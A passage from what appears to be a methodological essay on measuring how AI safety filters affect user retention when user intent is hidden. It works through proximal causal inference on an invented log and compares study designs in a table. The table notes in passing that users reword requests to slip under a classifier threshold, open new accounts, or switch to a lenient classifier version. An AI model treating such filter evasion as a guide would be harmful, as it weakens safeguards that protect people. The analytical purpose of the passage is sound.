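Treating such an answer as if it were intent can leave most of the bias in place. Suppose a survey marks 80% of ill-intentioned users in the invented log as suspicious, and 10% of benign ones. Matching on topic and survey result reduces the bias from −7.4 to −5.2 points, or by about 30%. Some bias remains because, among users with the same survey result, the filter still stops ill-intentioned users more often than benign ones.

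Verified professional status is harder to fake. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program loosens biology safeguards for approved professionals, and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber does something similar for security work. But because the filter treats verified users differently, matching them with each other may leave few who were filtered. Verification is more useful for restricting the study to a group in which almost everyone is benign, so that hidden intent can cause little bias. Operators also particularly want to keep verified professionals who still meet the filter. These professionals are not typical users, though, because they apply for verification expecting to be blocked and may have fewer alternatives than a student does.

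#### Two proxies can do what one cannot

Proximal causal inference uses two imperfect measures of the hidden confounder. *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* (2020) starts from the view that recorded covariates are at best proxies for what really drives treatment and outcome. Call the proxies Z and W. Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith (2024), in *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data*, list the conditions, which in the notation used here are

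W ⊥ Z | U, X

W ⊥ T | U, X

Z ⊥ Y | T, U, X

Given intent and the recorded covariates, the two proxies must be unrelated to each other, the filter must be unrelated to W, and Z must have no further connection with the outcome. Both proxies must also be informative about intent.

In the invented log, let W be the survey result, and let Z be a second measure that is equally accurate but whose errors are unrelated to W's. Among unfiltered users on ordinary topics, the return rate is 16.2 points lower for those Z marks as suspicious than for the others, and the share that W marks as suspicious is 37.9 points higher. Dividing 16.2 by 37.9 shows that each extra point in the share W marks goes with a return rate 0.43 points lower. This figure accounts for W's errors even if W's error rate is unknown.

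On ordinary topics, W marks 54.5% of the filtered users and 20.2% of the unfiltered ones. Multiplying this 34.3-point gap by −0.43 gives −14.7 points, which is exactly the hidden bias on those topics. The same calculation gives −6.1 points on security topics. The average bias over the filtered users is −7.4 points, and subtracting it from the matched estimate of −17.4 gives the true effect of −10 points.

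Real proxies are much harder to find. *Semiparametric proximal causal inference* (2020) explains that the analyst must correctly sort covariates into common causes of treatment and outcome, proxies related to the treatment, and proxies related to the outcome. *A regression-based approach for bidirectional proximal causal inference* (2025) describes a study that used the generosity of welfare payments as Z and the size of the prison population as W to address possible hidden socioeconomic differences.

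In a filter log, an account trust signal could serve as Z, which is allowed to influence the filter, but not as W. Verified status can't serve as W either, and it can't serve as Z if professionals return more often because of their jobs, unless the log records occupation.

Text seems a natural source of proxies, and Chen and colleagues tested it on hospital notes. They used two language models to predict a medical condition missing from the structured record. Drawing both predictions from the same note breaks the first condition, because an odd phrase can cause errors in both. Notes written after treatment can break the other conditions. Chen and colleagues therefore give each model a different note from before treatment, such as a nurse's note for one and a heart scan report for the other.

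Their method also assumes that nothing acts on the text. A prompt violates that assumption because the filter acts on it. W would have to come from something the filter never saw, such as a message to customer support from before the request. Even then, a person's writing style could make the two texts similar regardless of intent.

No test can confirm the three conditions, because all of them involve the hidden variable. Chen and colleagues suggest using the odds ratio between the two proxies as a warning sign. In their experiments, this check correctly flagged violations, and the estimates that passed it had little bias.

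### The designs compared

| Design | Source of variation | Assumption that replaces unconfoundedness | Users it describes | How hidden intent can still enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random filtering in a borderline band | Coin toss | The provider follows the toss, and users don't affect each other | People with borderline requests | Persistent users retry or open new accounts |
| Random wording or fallback | Coin toss after a flag | The same | Everyone the filter stops, but only for one response against another | People who quit leave no rating |
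| Shadow mode, then active filter | Whether a flag has consequences | The classifier flags the same kinds of people in both periods | Everyone the classifier flags | Ill-intentioned users leave or disguise requests once blocking starts |
| Regression discontinuity | Score just above or below the cutoff | Nothing else jumps at the cutoff | People at the threshold | Users learn the threshold and reword |
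| Dated change with a comparison group | Date of the update | Parallel trends | People whose treatment the update changed | The update changes who asks |
| Random classifier version | Strict or lenient version | The version matters only through filtering, and the strict one stops everyone the lenient one does | People only the strict version stops | Users switch accounts to get the lenient version |
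| Two proxies for intent | None beyond the ordinary log | Three independence conditions, and both proxies predict intent | Filtered users with comparable unfiltered ones | The proxies share errors, or one affects filtering or returning directly |
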